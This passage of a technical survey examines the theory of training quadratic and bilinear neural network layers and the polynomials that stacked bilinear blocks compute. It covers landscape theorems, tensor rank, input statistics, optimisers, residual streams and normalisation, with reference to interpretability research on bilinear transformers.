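| Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna | at least 2d | trained | unlimited | squared loss; no bad minima |
| *Stationary Points* | at least d | all +1 | random inputs with independent entries, teacher with d or more units | squared loss; start below the loss of every rank-deficient W |
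| Sarao Mannelli and colleagues | at least d | equal, positive | Gaussian inputs; one-unit teacher for the threshold of 2d | squared loss; gradient flow |
| Erba and colleagues | at least d | equal and positive, or ±1 with d or more of each | Gaussian inputs, n proportional to d², m* proportional to d | squared loss with weight decay; describes the global minimum |
| Martin and colleagues | at least m* for recovery | equal, positive | unlimited, Gaussian | squared loss; gradient flow |
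| Ben Arous and colleagues | constant for p > ½, proportional to m* for p < ½ | equal, positive | Gaussian, unlimited or one fresh example per step | squared loss; gradient flow, or online descent with perpendicular weights |

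## Many outputs, limited width and natural data in a single bilinear layer

Each MLP in the six-layer bilinear model of Pearce and colleagues has 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, which all 512 outputs share. Its inputs are internal vectors computed from text, and language models usually train on cross-entropy with the optimiser Adam. The layer differs from the networks in most of the theorems in each of these respects, but some of the differences matter much more than others.

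### One output on its own

For a single output, the theory fits the layer well. If no entry in that output's row of D is zero, the r bilinear units amount to r squared units with positive output weights and r with negative ones. Their weight vectors L_h + R_h and L_h − R_h can take any values, and replacing L and R with these sums and differences is an invertible linear change of variables, which neither creates nor removes minima. So the theorem of Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee for output weights of both signs applies to the layer as long as D stays fixed and r is at least d, the number of inputs. With 2,048 hidden units for 512 inputs, the layer is four times as wide as the theorem requires.

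Training normally changes D as well, and for quadratic networks this weakens the guarantee. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) therefore study a different property in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*. The weight settings whose loss is at most some level form one or more connected pieces, and they call a piece that contains no global minimum a spurious valley. If a network has no spurious valleys, every starting point is connected to a global minimum by a path along which the loss never rises. For one output and squared loss, they rule out spurious valleys at a width of 2d + 1. In *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025) reduce this width to d and allow any smooth convex loss, which settles a case that Kazemipour and colleagues had described as open.

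Flat bad minima still exist at every width, such as those where all hidden weights are zero and all output weights have the wrong sign. Arjevani and colleagues show that a region of starting points never leads to a good solution. During gradient flow, the quantity aₖ² − ½|wₖ|² stays constant for every hidden unit. If it starts positive, the output weight aₖ can never cross zero, because the quantity would be zero or negative there. If this holds for every unit and all output weights start positive, the network cannot learn a function that is negative everywhere, however wide it is. With random signs, such a start becomes less likely as the width grows.

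A bilinear layer with one output does not have these minima. If r is at least d, every local minimum is global even when L, R and D all train, for any inputs and any smooth convex loss. Let G again be the gradient of the loss with respect to S, and suppose that G is not zero at some local minimum. If every a_h is nonzero, the argument for fixed output weights of both signs gives a contradiction. If some a_h is zero, its hidden unit contributes nothing, so we can use it to lower the loss. When G sends both L_h and R_h to zero, we set a_h to ε³ and add εu to L_h and εv to R_h. The loss changes by ε⁵uᵀGv plus terms of order ε⁶, and we can choose u and v to make uᵀGv negative. When G does not send both rows to zero, we can lower the loss by an amount of order ε³ by setting a_h to ε² and changing one of the rows by εu.

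These points can be extremely flat, though. For instance, the loss does not curve downward in any direction when all the weights are zero, so the theorem that gradient descent avoids strict saddles does not apply there.

### From a matrix to a tensor

Now let the layer have M outputs. In terms of squared units, output i is xᵀSᵢx with

Sᵢ = Aᵢ₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + Aᵢₘwₘwₘᵀ

All outputs share the same weight vectors and differ only in the coefficients Aᵢₖ. For one output, the eigenvectors of S provide a smallest possible set of squared units. This doesn't work for several outputs, because two symmetric matrices have a common set of perpendicular eigenvectors only if they commute, and the matrices Sᵢ generally do not.

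In a layer with two inputs and the outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, each output needs two squared units on its own, but the two together need three. Let S₁ and S₂ be the symmetric matrices of the two outputs. If two shared units were enough, S₁⁻¹S₂ would have the form W⁻¹ΛW with a real diagonal matrix Λ, so its eigenvalues would be real. But S₁⁻¹S₂ is a rotation by 90 degrees, whose eigenvalues are i and −i. Three squared units are enough, for example the squares of x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. With bilinear units, two are enough, because 2x₁x₂ is already a product of two linear functions and x₁² − x₂² equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂).

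For networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power, Arjevani and colleagues find that narrow networks can compute only a set of functions with zero volume, while sufficiently wide ones can compute every function in the class. At widths in between, the set has positive volume but does not include every function. With squares and one output, no such widths exist, because both thresholds are at width d. The example shows that they can exist with two outputs. Two squared units can compute almost any pair for which S₁⁻¹S₂ has real eigenvalues but no pair for which they are complex, and both kinds of pair have positive volume.

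In the model of Pearce and colleagues, the matrices S₁, …, S₅₁₂ have 131,328 free entries each, or about 67.2 million in total, while the layer has only about 3.1 million weights. The layer can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 512 quadratic functions. To compute nearly all of them, it would need at least 43,834 hidden units, because each unit adds 1,536 weights, two of which are redundant under rescaling.

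With four or fewer outputs, the same layer is wide enough to compute any combination of quadratic functions, because each output can have at least 512 hidden units to itself, which is enough for any quadratic function. With 17 or more outputs, the layer can't compute every combination, because the functions have more coefficients than the layer has weights. With 5 to 16 outputs, comparing the number of coefficients with the number of weights isn't enough to determine whether it can.

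### Why the training proof fails for many outputs

The proof for one output uses numbers cₖ, not all zero, for which the sum of cₖaₖwₖ is zero. With M outputs, the changes to all the matrices Sᵢ have to cancel at once, so the sum of cₖAᵢₖwₖ must be zero for every i. This gives Md equations instead of d, and a nonzero solution is guaranteed only if the number of squared units exceeds Md, which is 262,144 in our example. Even then the proof fails, because there are now M gradient matrices G₁, …, G_M. The numbers cₖ give an inequality for only one weighted sum of these matrices, but at a global minimum over all quadratic functions each matrix must be zero.

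Venturi and colleagues avoid this problem with a much larger width. They show that a network with any number of outputs has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden units as the space of functions has dimensions. This holds for any convex loss and any input distribution for which the relevant averages are finite. For squared units, the dimension is d(d+1)/2. The squared units given by almost any d(d+1)/2 weight vectors form a basis of all quadratic functions, so the output weights alone can fit any quadratic function, and the loss is convex in those weights when the hidden weights are fixed. This is true for any number of outputs, so the required width does not depend on M. For 512 inputs, the required width is 131,328, while the layer's 2,048 bilinear units correspond to only 4,096 squared ones. For a finite data set, the number of examples can replace d(d+1)/2 if it is smaller,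 but language models train on far too many tokens for this to help.

Kazemipour and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no other results for quadratic networks with several outputs, although this theorem covers them. Their method adds a trainable multiple of |x|² to the output. They prove that with this term, one output and at least d hidden units, stochastic gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum with probability one. Adding this term would require almost no change to a transformer. The normalisation step before the MLP gives all inputs nearly the same length, up to learned scales that L and R can absorb, so |x|² is nearly constant and an output bias has nearly the same effect.

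They state that the result extends to several outputs, each with its own multiple of |x|². However, with several outputs, a width of d no longer guarantees that the network can represent every quadratic target. For example, a network with 512 squared units cannot represent most combinations of 512 quadratic functions, so even the global minimum of its loss may be far from the best quadratic fit.

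Another option is to solve a convex problem instead of running gradient descent. *Theoretical insights* and the work of Du and Lee compare training with a convex problem in S, and *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (2021) constructs such a problem for networks with several outputs. Its unknowns are two symmetric matrices per output, and its optimal value is the same as that of training the network with a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights. The network's weights can be constructed from the solution. This penalty makes the outputs separable, because giving each output its own copy of a shared hidden unit changes neither the function nor the penalty. But the copies can make the network very large. If each of 512 outputs needs 512 units, the total is 262,144. In a layer with only 2,048 hidden units, the outputs have to share units, so the convex problem does not describe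 the layer's training.

Arjevani and colleagues prove that a one-output network too narrow to approximate every function in its class has bad minima for some convex loss. The average of two functions that a narrow network can compute is often one that it cannot compute, so the set of functions it can compute is not convex. One can then choose a convex loss with separate minima in different parts of that set. The same reasoning applies to a layer with 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs. The loss in the proof may be very different from cross-entropy, so the result does not show that real training gets stuck, only that no theorem can rule this out for all convex losses.

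### Approximating a layer with fewer hidden units

A single symmetric matrix always has a best rank-r approximation. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this approximation keeps the r eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, if errors in all entries count equally. Arjevani and colleagues extend this to the squared loss with isotropic Gaussian inputs (independent entries of equal variance). Any r of the teacher's eigenvectors then give a stationary point. Each kept eigenvalue shifts by the sum of the discarded ones divided by r + 2, the formula Martin and colleagues found for positive output weights.

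Martin and colleagues found no bad minima at any width, provided the output weights all have the same sign. In an experiment by Arjevani and colleagues, the teacher has five inputs and eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5, and the student has three squared units whose output weights are also trained. The best student drops −2 and 1 and shifts the other eigenvalues by (−2 + 1)/5, to −4.2, 2.8 and 4.8. The theory leaves six candidates for local minima. In 1,000 runs with 50,000 Gaussian examples, stochastic gradient descent ended near four of them, so which eigenvectors a narrow student learns often depends on the starting point.

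The minima differ in how many positive and how many negative directions the student keeps. Each bilinear unit contributes one direction of each sign, so a bilinear layer with one output does not have to give up a direction of one sign to keep one of the other.

With several outputs, a best approximation may not exist at all. Suppose a layer with two hidden units is to compute the outputs x₁x₂ and x₁x₄ + x₂x₃. Let one hidden unit compute x₁x₂ and the other

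(x₁ + εx₃)(x₂ + εx₄) = x₁x₂ + ε(x₁x₄ + x₂x₃) + ε²x₃x₄

Subtracting the first unit from the second and dividing by ε gives x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + εx₃x₄, so we can make the error as small as we like by shrinking ε. But two units can never make it zero. That would require two combinations of the outputs, not multiples of each other, that each factor into a product of two linear functions, and only x₁x₂ and its multiples do. As the error falls, the output weights ±1/ε grow without limit and the hidden units become nearly identical. Three hidden units can fit both outputs exactly by computing x₁x₂, x₁x₄ and x₂x₃.

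*Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* shows that, for tensors with three or more indices, a best approximation of rank r can fail to exist for every r from 2 up to the tensor's smallest dimension, however the error is measured. The set of tensors with no best approximation at some lower rank has positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor may well belong to it. A best approximation always exists for matrices and for rank one. For a tensor with 512 entries in each direction, the range ends at 512, so the theorem is relevant to compressing a layer to a few hundred hidden units but does not directly cover 2,048 units. Weight decay penalises large weights, which ensures that the penalised loss has a minimum, but the solution then depends on the strength of the penalty.

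Finding good approximations is hard too. According to *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009), many natural problems about tensors with three indices are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, while the corresponding matrix problems are routine. These results concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard it is to approximate the tensors of trained layers. In trained image classifiers, the individual interaction matrices often have low rank, which makes each output easier to approximate on its own.

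One can also avoid the tensor by arranging its entries in a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. The best low-rank approximation of this matrix exists and is easy to compute. It identifies the most important output directions, but each direction has its own complete interaction matrix, so the approximation does not provide a smaller set of hidden units.

### Correlated inputs

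The inputs to an MLP are far from isotropic. In language models the variance of the activations often falls roughly as a power law from the strongest direction to the weakest. For Gaussian inputs, this changes less than one might expect. Any Gaussian vector x with mean zero and covariance matrix K is a linear transformation x = Ay of an isotropic vector y, with AAᵀ = K. Since

xᵀSx = yᵀ(AᵀSA)y

a network with hidden weights wₖ on x computes the same function as one with hidden weights Aᵀwₖ on y. If A is invertible, the minima and saddles of the two loss surfaces correspond exactly.

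Many of the results for isotropic inputs therefore carry over. A student with positive output weights and as many hidden units as the teacher still has no bad minima, and a narrower one learns the top eigenvectors of AᵀS*A in place of those of S*. The threshold of 2d examples for a one-unit teacher remains the same too, because it only concerns which matrices fit the data. Arjevani and colleagues give a formula for the moments of correlated Gaussian inputs, from which the average squared error follows. With Δ = S − S*, it is

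2 tr(ΔKΔK) + (tr(ΔK))²

The speed of training does not carry over. If the variances are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/512, an error in the coefficient Δⱼₖ has weight 1/(jk) in the first term. The weight for the square of the weakest direction is 262,144 times smaller than for the strongest, so gradient descent corrects errors there very slowly. Weight decay does not carry over either, because |wₖ|² and |Aᵀwₖ|² are different penalties. This affects the exact error formulas of Erba and colleagues, which assume isotropic inputs. The scaling laws of Ben Arous and colleagues also assume isotropic inputs, and their power law describes the teacher's eigenvalues, not the input variances.

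Correlation also affects what we can learn from the weights. The error hardly depends on the coefficients for weak directions, so training may leave them far from their best values, yet these coefficients appear in the interaction matrix like any others. In the extreme case, many matrices fit the data equally well. Arjevani and colleagues show that the examples determine S only if no nonzero quadratic form is zero on all of them. With 512 input dimensions, 131,328 examples in general position are enough, but no number of examples can determine S if the activations all lie in a smaller subspace.

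### Inputs that are not Gaussian

A universality result extends a conclusion about Gaussian inputs to a wider class of inputs. With squared loss, unlimited data and a quadratic teacher, the loss is an average of (xᵀΔx)², so it depends on the inputs only through their fourth moments, the averages of the products xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. Two distributions with the same fourth moments therefore have the same loss surface. For 512-dimensional inputs, there are about 2.9 billion of these moments.

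If the input distribution is the same in every direction, as when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, its moments of any given order match those of a standard Gaussian up to a common factor. Normalisation puts a transformer's activations close to a sphere, but the activations produced by text are not spread evenly over it.

For independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment μ₄, the average squared error is

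2‖Δ‖² + (tr Δ)² + (μ₄ − 3)(Δ₁₁² + … + Δ_dd²)

A Gaussian has μ₄ = 3, so the last term vanishes. Martin and colleagues point out that their results hold for any independent entries whose first four moments match a Gaussian's, but do not cover the extra term. This term can be large if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, as interpretability researchers often assume. For example, an entry that is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise ±10 has variance 1 but μ₄ = 100, so the last term has coefficient 97, compared with 2 and 1 for the others.

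Arjevani and colleagues show how much non-Gaussian inputs can change the loss surface. For a student with one hidden unit and d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, there are generally d stationary points, one for each eigenvector of the teacher. For certain other distributions with independent entries, and for a set of teachers with positive volume, there are (3^d − 1)/2. That is 121 instead of 5 when d = 5, and about 10²⁴⁴ when d = 512. The theorem does not establish how many of these are minima, and it does not concern text. But when the researchers repeated the five-input experiment with entries drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the 1,000 runs ended in 42 distinct networks, compared with 5 for Gaussian inputs.

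With limited data, universality applies when the dimensions are large. Erba and colleagues use it in their proof, but they state the theorem for standard Gaussian inputs and only remark that one could relax this assumption along the lines of the earlier proof for the Bayes-optimal error. Even the relaxed theorem would cover only synthetic data with a quadratic teacher. Any non-quadratic part of the target acts as noise for the student, and in next-token prediction this part is probably large.

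### Cross-entropy and Adam

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. It is convex in the scores from which softmax computes the probabilities, so theorems that allow any smooth convex loss cover a single bilinear layer that produces the scores directly. Du and Lee's theorem covers one output, which corresponds to a choice between two classes, with fixed positive output weights. In 2025, Arjevani and colleagues extended this to trained output weights of either sign. Their result needs only as many hidden units as inputs, so for 512 inputs the required width is 512, compared with 131,328 in the general theorem of Venturi and colleagues. For more than one output, the required width is still 131,328.

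If some quadratic function classifies all the training data correctly, scaling it up brings the cross-entropy ever closer to zero without reaching it, so the loss has no global minimum. If the loss also has no other local minima, the statement that all local minima are global is true but doesn't help predict where training goes. Du and Lee avoid this problem by including weight decay. The absence of spurious valleys is informative even without weight decay, because it guarantees a path along which the loss approaches its infimum.

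The results that predict the error all use squared loss. For cross-entropy, fourth moments do not determine the loss surface, so the formulas above have no simple counterpart. Erba and colleagues say that their method extends directly to any strictly convex problem of the same matrix form, but they work out the error only for squared loss. Inside a transformer, the loss is not convex in an MLP's output, because later layers process that output.

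The theory's equations for training also depend on the optimiser. Under gradient flow with output weights of +1, the hidden weights change at the rate −2WG, so S = WᵀW changes at the rate −2(GS + SG). This rate depends on W only through S, which is why Martin and colleagues and Ben Arous and colleagues can follow training without tracking individual hidden units. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Rotating the hidden units leaves S unchanged but changes the individual gradients, which can change how Adam updates S. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore learn different functions from the same data under Adam, so no equation in S alone can describe its training.

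Adam also does not preserve aₖ² − ½|wₖ|², so the argument about output weights that never change sign does not apply to it. In the common variant AdamW, weight decay shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, so training no longer minimises the penalised loss. Erba and colleagues compute the error at that loss's minimum.

None of the theorems above about the course of training covers Adam. The closest is the 2025 result of Ben Arous and colleagues, which covers stochastic gradient descent with constraints on the weight vectors. The landscape theorems hold for any optimiser because they describe the loss surface. But proving that training reaches a minimum also requires a theorem about the optimiser, and the strict-saddle theorem is about gradient descent.

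### What theorems for arbitrary data leave open

One could reply that most of these worries about data don't matter. The theorem of Du and Lee holds for any data set, and so do the landscape theorems of Soltanolkotabi, Venturi, Arjevani and their respective colleagues. If there are no bad minima whatever the inputs, there are none when the inputs are activations computed from text.

This reply is correct for one output. But the theorems concern only the training error, and Du and Lee state that arbitrary data allow no guarantee for new inputs. To bound the error on new inputs, they assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. The tokens of a document are not independent, and the distribution of an MLP's inputs changes while a transformer trains, because the layers before it are still learning.

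If we accept independence, Du and Lee's general bound does allow inputs that are neither Gaussian nor isotropic. Suppose that every input has squared length d, as after normalisation. Write λ₁ for the average squared size of the inputs along their strongest direction, which is 1 for isotropic inputs. Their theorem then bounds the gap between the error on new inputs and the error on training inputs by a constant times

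M²√(dλ₁ log d / n)

where M² is again a bound on the sum of squared hidden weights. For isotropic inputs this is the Gaussian bound with an additional factor of √(log d). For a power law in which the variances fall as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on over 512 directions, λ₁ is about 75, so the bound calls for 75 times as many examples. In the worst case, where all inputs lie along one line, λ₁ equals d and the number of examples grows as d² log d.

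These numbers are upper limits and probably pessimistic. A power law also means that most directions hardly affect the output, so a network may do well on new inputs without having learned those directions. The exact formulas show this effect for isotropic inputs and low-rank teachers, but they do not cover a power law in the data. The bound assumes one output, output weights of +1 and a loss with bounded slope, so it does not yet cover a bilinear layer with 512 outputs.

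## The polynomial computed by stacked layers with residual connections

An interaction matrix describes a bilinear layer in terms of its input. For the first layer, that input is the data. The second layer receives the first layer's output, which is already quadratic in the data, so the two layers together compute a polynomial of higher degree. The weights still determine this polynomial exactly, but it soon becomes too large to write down as layers are added.

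### Degree and number of coefficients

For a layer with matrices D, L and R, let

B(p, q) = ½D(Lp ⊙ Rq + Lq ⊙ Rp)

B(p, q) = B(q, p), and B(x, x) is the layer's output for the input x. Two layers without biases or residual connections compute B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)). Every output of the first layer has degree 2, and the second layer multiplies two such outputs, so each term of the result has exactly four input factors. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2^L, which is 64 for six layers.

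Such a stack has no terms of lower degree. For example, two layers cannot compute x₁x₂, although one layer can. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) study stacks of bilinear layers, which they call χ-nets, in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. They regard the missing terms as a serious handicap because real-world problems often depend on terms of low degree, so they append a constant 1 to the input. A term that uses the constant for some of its factors has a lower degree, which lets the network compute polynomials of any degree up to 2^L.

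A polynomial of degree at most n in d variables has (d + n)!/(d! n!) coefficients. The table compares this number for one output with the number of weights in a stack whose layers each have 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units.

| Layers | Highest degree | Coefficients of one output | Weights in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,841 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | about 2.9 billion | 6.3 million |
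| 3 | 8 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 9.4 million |
| 6 | 64 | about 10⁸⁶ | 18.9 million |

With two layers, the polynomial for a single output has about 460 times as many coefficients as the stack has weights, and the polynomials for all 512 outputs have about 1.5 trillion coefficients in total. The stack can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of degree-4 polynomials, and changing one weight changes a great many coefficients.

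### How a tree stores the polynomial

In a stack of two layers, output i is a sum over all choices of four inputs. The entry that belongs to xⱼxₖxₗxₘ is

T_ijklm = Σ_pq (B₂)_ipq (B₁)_pjk (B₁)_qlm

where p and q run over the outputs of the first layer. One can draw this formula as a tree with B₂ at the root, two copies of B₁ as branches and four copies of x as leaves. With L layers, the tree has 2^L leaves and 2^L − 1 copies of layers, but only L of these copies are different. For six layers, that makes 64 leaves and 63 copies of six layers. Running the network is cheap because identical branches give identical results, so the computer evaluates each layer only once.

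This tree is a tensor network, which represents a large array of coefficients through sums over a set of small arrays. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, the full array for K outputs and degree n has K(d + 1)ⁿ entries, while the tree's storage grows only linearly with the number of layers. Doubling the degree requires one more layer. For one output of degree 4 and 512 inputs, the full array would have about 69 billion entries, more than the 2.9 billion coefficients, because it lists the same product once for every order of its factors.

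The formula gives any single entry as a sum of 512 × 512 products, without computing the others. Some algorithms also compare or compress whole networks by working directly on the tree. But it is harder to tell from the tree than from an interaction matrix whether two networks compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another does the same with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but their arrays T differ even after symmetrizing every layer. Averaging T over all orders of its input indices would remove the difference. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average only within each layer, because the full average would require writing out the whole array and would lose the tree structure.

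### Adding the residual stream

With a residual stream, and leaving attention and normalisation aside, two bilinear blocks compute

h₁ = x + B₁(x, x)

h₂ = h₁ + B₂(h₁, h₁)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

h₂ = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

The five terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Without residual connections, the two layers would compute only the last term. The residual connections therefore leave the highest degree unchanged but add lower-degree terms, even when the layers have no biases.

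The second block appears in three terms. In B₂(x, x) it acts directly on the data, and its interaction matrices describe this term exactly. In the other two it acts on the first block's output, either alone or together with the data. Anyone who reads the second block's interaction matrices as if the data were its input would miss these two terms.

The low-degree terms stay fairly simple at any depth. The quadratic part is the sum of Bᵢ(x, x) over all L blocks. A single bilinear layer could compute it by placing all the hidden units side by side, which would take 12,288 units for six blocks of 2,048. The cubic part has one term for each pair of blocks, in which the later block multiplies the data by the earlier block's output, so six blocks give 15 terms. Swapping some hidden units between two blocks would leave the quadratic part unchanged, but it would generally change the cubic part because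 that part depends on the order of the blocks.

### Input size decides which terms matter

In the smallest example, the stream is a single number and the two blocks add ah² and bh², with a = b = 0.1. The first block turns x into x + 0.1x², and the second turns this into

x + 0.2x² + 0.02x³ + 0.001x⁴

The size of each term depends strongly on x:

| x | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic | Total |
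|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.221 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 122,100 |
| −10 | −10 | 20 | −20 | 10 | 0 |

At x = 1, the linear term makes up 82 percent of the total, and dropping the cubic and quartic terms changes the result by less than 2 percent. At x = 10, the cubic and quartic terms make up half the total. At x = −10, all four terms have the same magnitudes as at x = 10 but sum to zero, so dropping some of them can give a result far from the true output.

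Multiplying the input by ten has the same effect on the proportions as multiplying both coefficients by ten, so neither small weights nor small inputs are enough on their own. In a real network, one would have to compare the size of what a block adds with the size of the stream it reads. The weights determine every coefficient exactly, but which coefficients matter also depends on the size of the inputs.

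With six blocks instead of two, and x = 1 as before, the linear term's share of the output falls from 82 to 47 percent, though no block adds much on its own. The output is about 2.12. The linear term is still 1, the quadratic term is 0.6 and the cubic term is 0.3, which leaves about 0.22 for all the degrees from 4 to 64. Dooms and colleagues found experimentally that the early layers of a trained image classifier were nearly linear, but this does not follow from the algebra.

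### Scale invariance

Scaling the input of a single bilinear layer without biases by c multiplies its output by c², since B(cx, cx) = c²B(x, x). The output therefore keeps its direction, and each hidden unit keeps its share of the output. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, claims that this property holds for whole networks, so that a direction in the first layer affects the same later components in the same ratios, however much one scales it.

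This is true of a plain stack without biases, where scaling the input by c multiplies the output by c to the power 2^L, but not of a stack with a residual stream, as the table above shows. With a residual stream, scaling the input can also change the output's direction. Suppose the stream has two entries and a block adds 0.1x₁² to the second entry. The input (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.1), which points almost along the first axis, while (100, 0) becomes (100, 1,000), which points almost along the second. Biases also break the invariance, because they add terms of lower degree within a layer.

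If a ReLU network has residual connections and no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies both the residual stream and every layer's output by c, so the ratios between them stay the same. In a bilinear network with the same residual connections, these ratios change.

In the comments under Riggs's post, a reader first took scale invariance to be useful for steering, a technique in which researchers add a vector s to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The reader then withdrew the idea, since adding a vector is not the same as rescaling the activations. If the added vector is cs, Sharkey's expansion for a mixture of two features gives

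B(x + cs, x + cs) = B(x, x) + 2cB(x, s) + c²B(s, s)

Doubling c doubles the middle term and quadruples the last, so the direction of the change depends on how strongly one steers. The three terms still separate exactly, which they would not in a ReLU layer. Once s is known, one can use the weights to compute B(s, s) and the matrix that maps any x to B(x, s).

### What normalisation does to the polynomial

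High degrees make a network numerically fragile. In the example with one number and six blocks, an input of 10 grows to 20, 60, 420, 18,060 and 32,634,420, and after the sixth block the value exceeds 10¹⁴. Trained weights need not behave this badly, but most transformers guard against growth in any case by normalising the stream before each block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

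n(h) = h / √(|h|²/d)

The output of RMSNorm, n(h), always has length √d, apart from the effects of learned scales and a small constant that prevents division by zero. A nonconstant polynomial grows without limit in some direction, so no polynomial can compute n(h). A network with RMSNorm is therefore not a polynomial, even if all its MLPs are bilinear and it has no attention.

Normalisation also reverses the effect of input size. A block that reads the normalised stream adds

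B(n(h), n(h)) = d B(h, h) / |h|²

which is the same for h and for 10h. The larger the stream, the less the block changes it in relative terms. With normalisation, the block from the example with two entries turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.2) and (100, 0) into (100, 0.2). The linear term now dominates for large inputs, whereas without normalisation it dominated for small ones.

Riggs wrote in the comments that RMSNorm "can be treated as a tensor network as well". He gave no derivation there but referred to a forthcoming explanation by Dooms. Taken literally, the claim cannot be right, because a tensor network built only from copies of the input and fixed numbers computes a polynomial, and RMSNorm is not a polynomial.

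A weaker version does hold for a stack of bilinear MLPs without biases. The formula for the normalised block contains no square root, because the layer multiplies two normalised vectors and the two roots combine. Each entry of the stream is therefore a ratio of two polynomials. Write the stream as p/q, where p is a vector of polynomials and q is a single polynomial, and start with p = x and q = 1. Each block replaces them with

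p′ = |p|²p + d q B(p, p)

q′ = |p|²q

Both updates use only sums and products, so p and q each have an exact tensor network, and a single division at the end gives the stream. However, the degree of p triples with every block, so it is 729 after six blocks, compared with 64 without normalisation. A normalisation just before the final scores would reintroduce one square root, though this only multiplies all the scores at a position by the same positive number.

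Normalisation makes exact weight analysis of such a stack harder but does not rule it out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, for instance, compute the average product of two networks' outputs over Gaussian inputs directly from the weights, using known formulas for the averages of products of Gaussian variables. These formulas do not apply to the ratios that normalisation introduces. One could treat the norm as a given number for each input, but then the coefficients would change with every input, as they do in *TensorLens*.

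Another option is to broaden the definition of "tensor network". A reader of Riggs's post suggested replacing ordinary addition and multiplication with other pairs of operations, such as maximum and addition, which would allow more nonlinear functions. Riggs replied that his recent work needs ordinary arithmetic because it relies on linear algebra tools such as cosine similarity. He also conceded that his models normalise the queries and keys inside attention, and that this step is not a tensor network in his sense.

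### Normalising without leaving the polynomials

Dooms and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing activations during training by an average norm instead of each input's own norm. After training, this average is a fixed number c. Since L(h/c) equals (L/c)h, they can fold c into a neighbouring matrix, leaving exactly a polynomial.

Folding in a fixed number is exact only because the network was trained with an average. The same step would change the output of a network trained with ordinary RMSNorm for every input whose norm differs from the average. Even in the networks of Dooms and colleagues, the average does not correct for inputs of unusual length. If a vector is twice as long as usual, a bilinear layer without biases returns four times its usual output, and a plain stack of two such layers returns sixteen times as much.

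On small images this did not prevent training. Dooms and colleagues trained χ-nets with one to four layers to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. Accuracy rose from 83.8 percent with one layer to 86.5 percent with four, while comparable ReLU networks went from 85.7 to 88.0 percent. The gap did not widen with depth, staying between 1.5 and 2.2 points. Four layers of degree 2 give a polynomial of only degree 16, so we can infer little from this experiment about stacks as deep as those in large language models.

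The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues computes a polynomial in the token embeddings, then rescales the result once at the end. The rescaling multiplies all scores in the sequence by the same factor, so it can make the model's predictions more or less confident but cannot change which token ranks highest. Because the model has only two layers, it provides little evidence on whether a deep polynomial network can train without normalisation between layers.

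### The objection that there are too many terms

Each term in the expansion of the residual stream corresponds to one way of passing the data through the blocks. One block gives 2 terms and two blocks give the 5 listed above. Adding a block to a stack with T terms gives T + T(T + 1)/2 terms, because the new block can combine any two existing terms, including a term with itself. Three blocks therefore give 20 terms, four give 230, five give 26,795 and six give about 359 million. Bilinear attention would add even more terms because it multiplies more factors together.

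Some researchers have already tried to understand language models by expanding them in this way. A reader of Riggs's post pointed out that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran similar experiments in 2022 but never published them. Riggs replied that Redwood seemed to have worked with ordinary networks, and that their method would also fail on tensor transformers because the number of polynomial terms would explode in the same way.

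In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the work and correct part of this guess. Greenblatt wanted to know how small language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He rewrote each model as a sum of terms of different orders. First-order terms describe how single words affect the prediction, second-order terms how pairs affect it, and so on. He says the method worked better on "polynomial language models" than on the usual architecture of the time, so Redwood did use models of roughly the kind Riggs had in mind.

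Greenblatt recalls that fifth-order terms led to enormous tensor expressions that were tricky to compute efficiently enough. Many questions don't require a list of terms, which is a good answer to this part of the objection. Running a network with six blocks adds up all 359 million terms in six steps. To find how much each degree contributes for a given input, one can carry a separate vector for each degree through the network. Whenever a block multiplies a part of degree i by a part of degree j, it adds the product to the part of degree i + j. After six blocks there are only 64 vectors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly compute overall properties of a network's coefficients one layer at a time, without building the full array.

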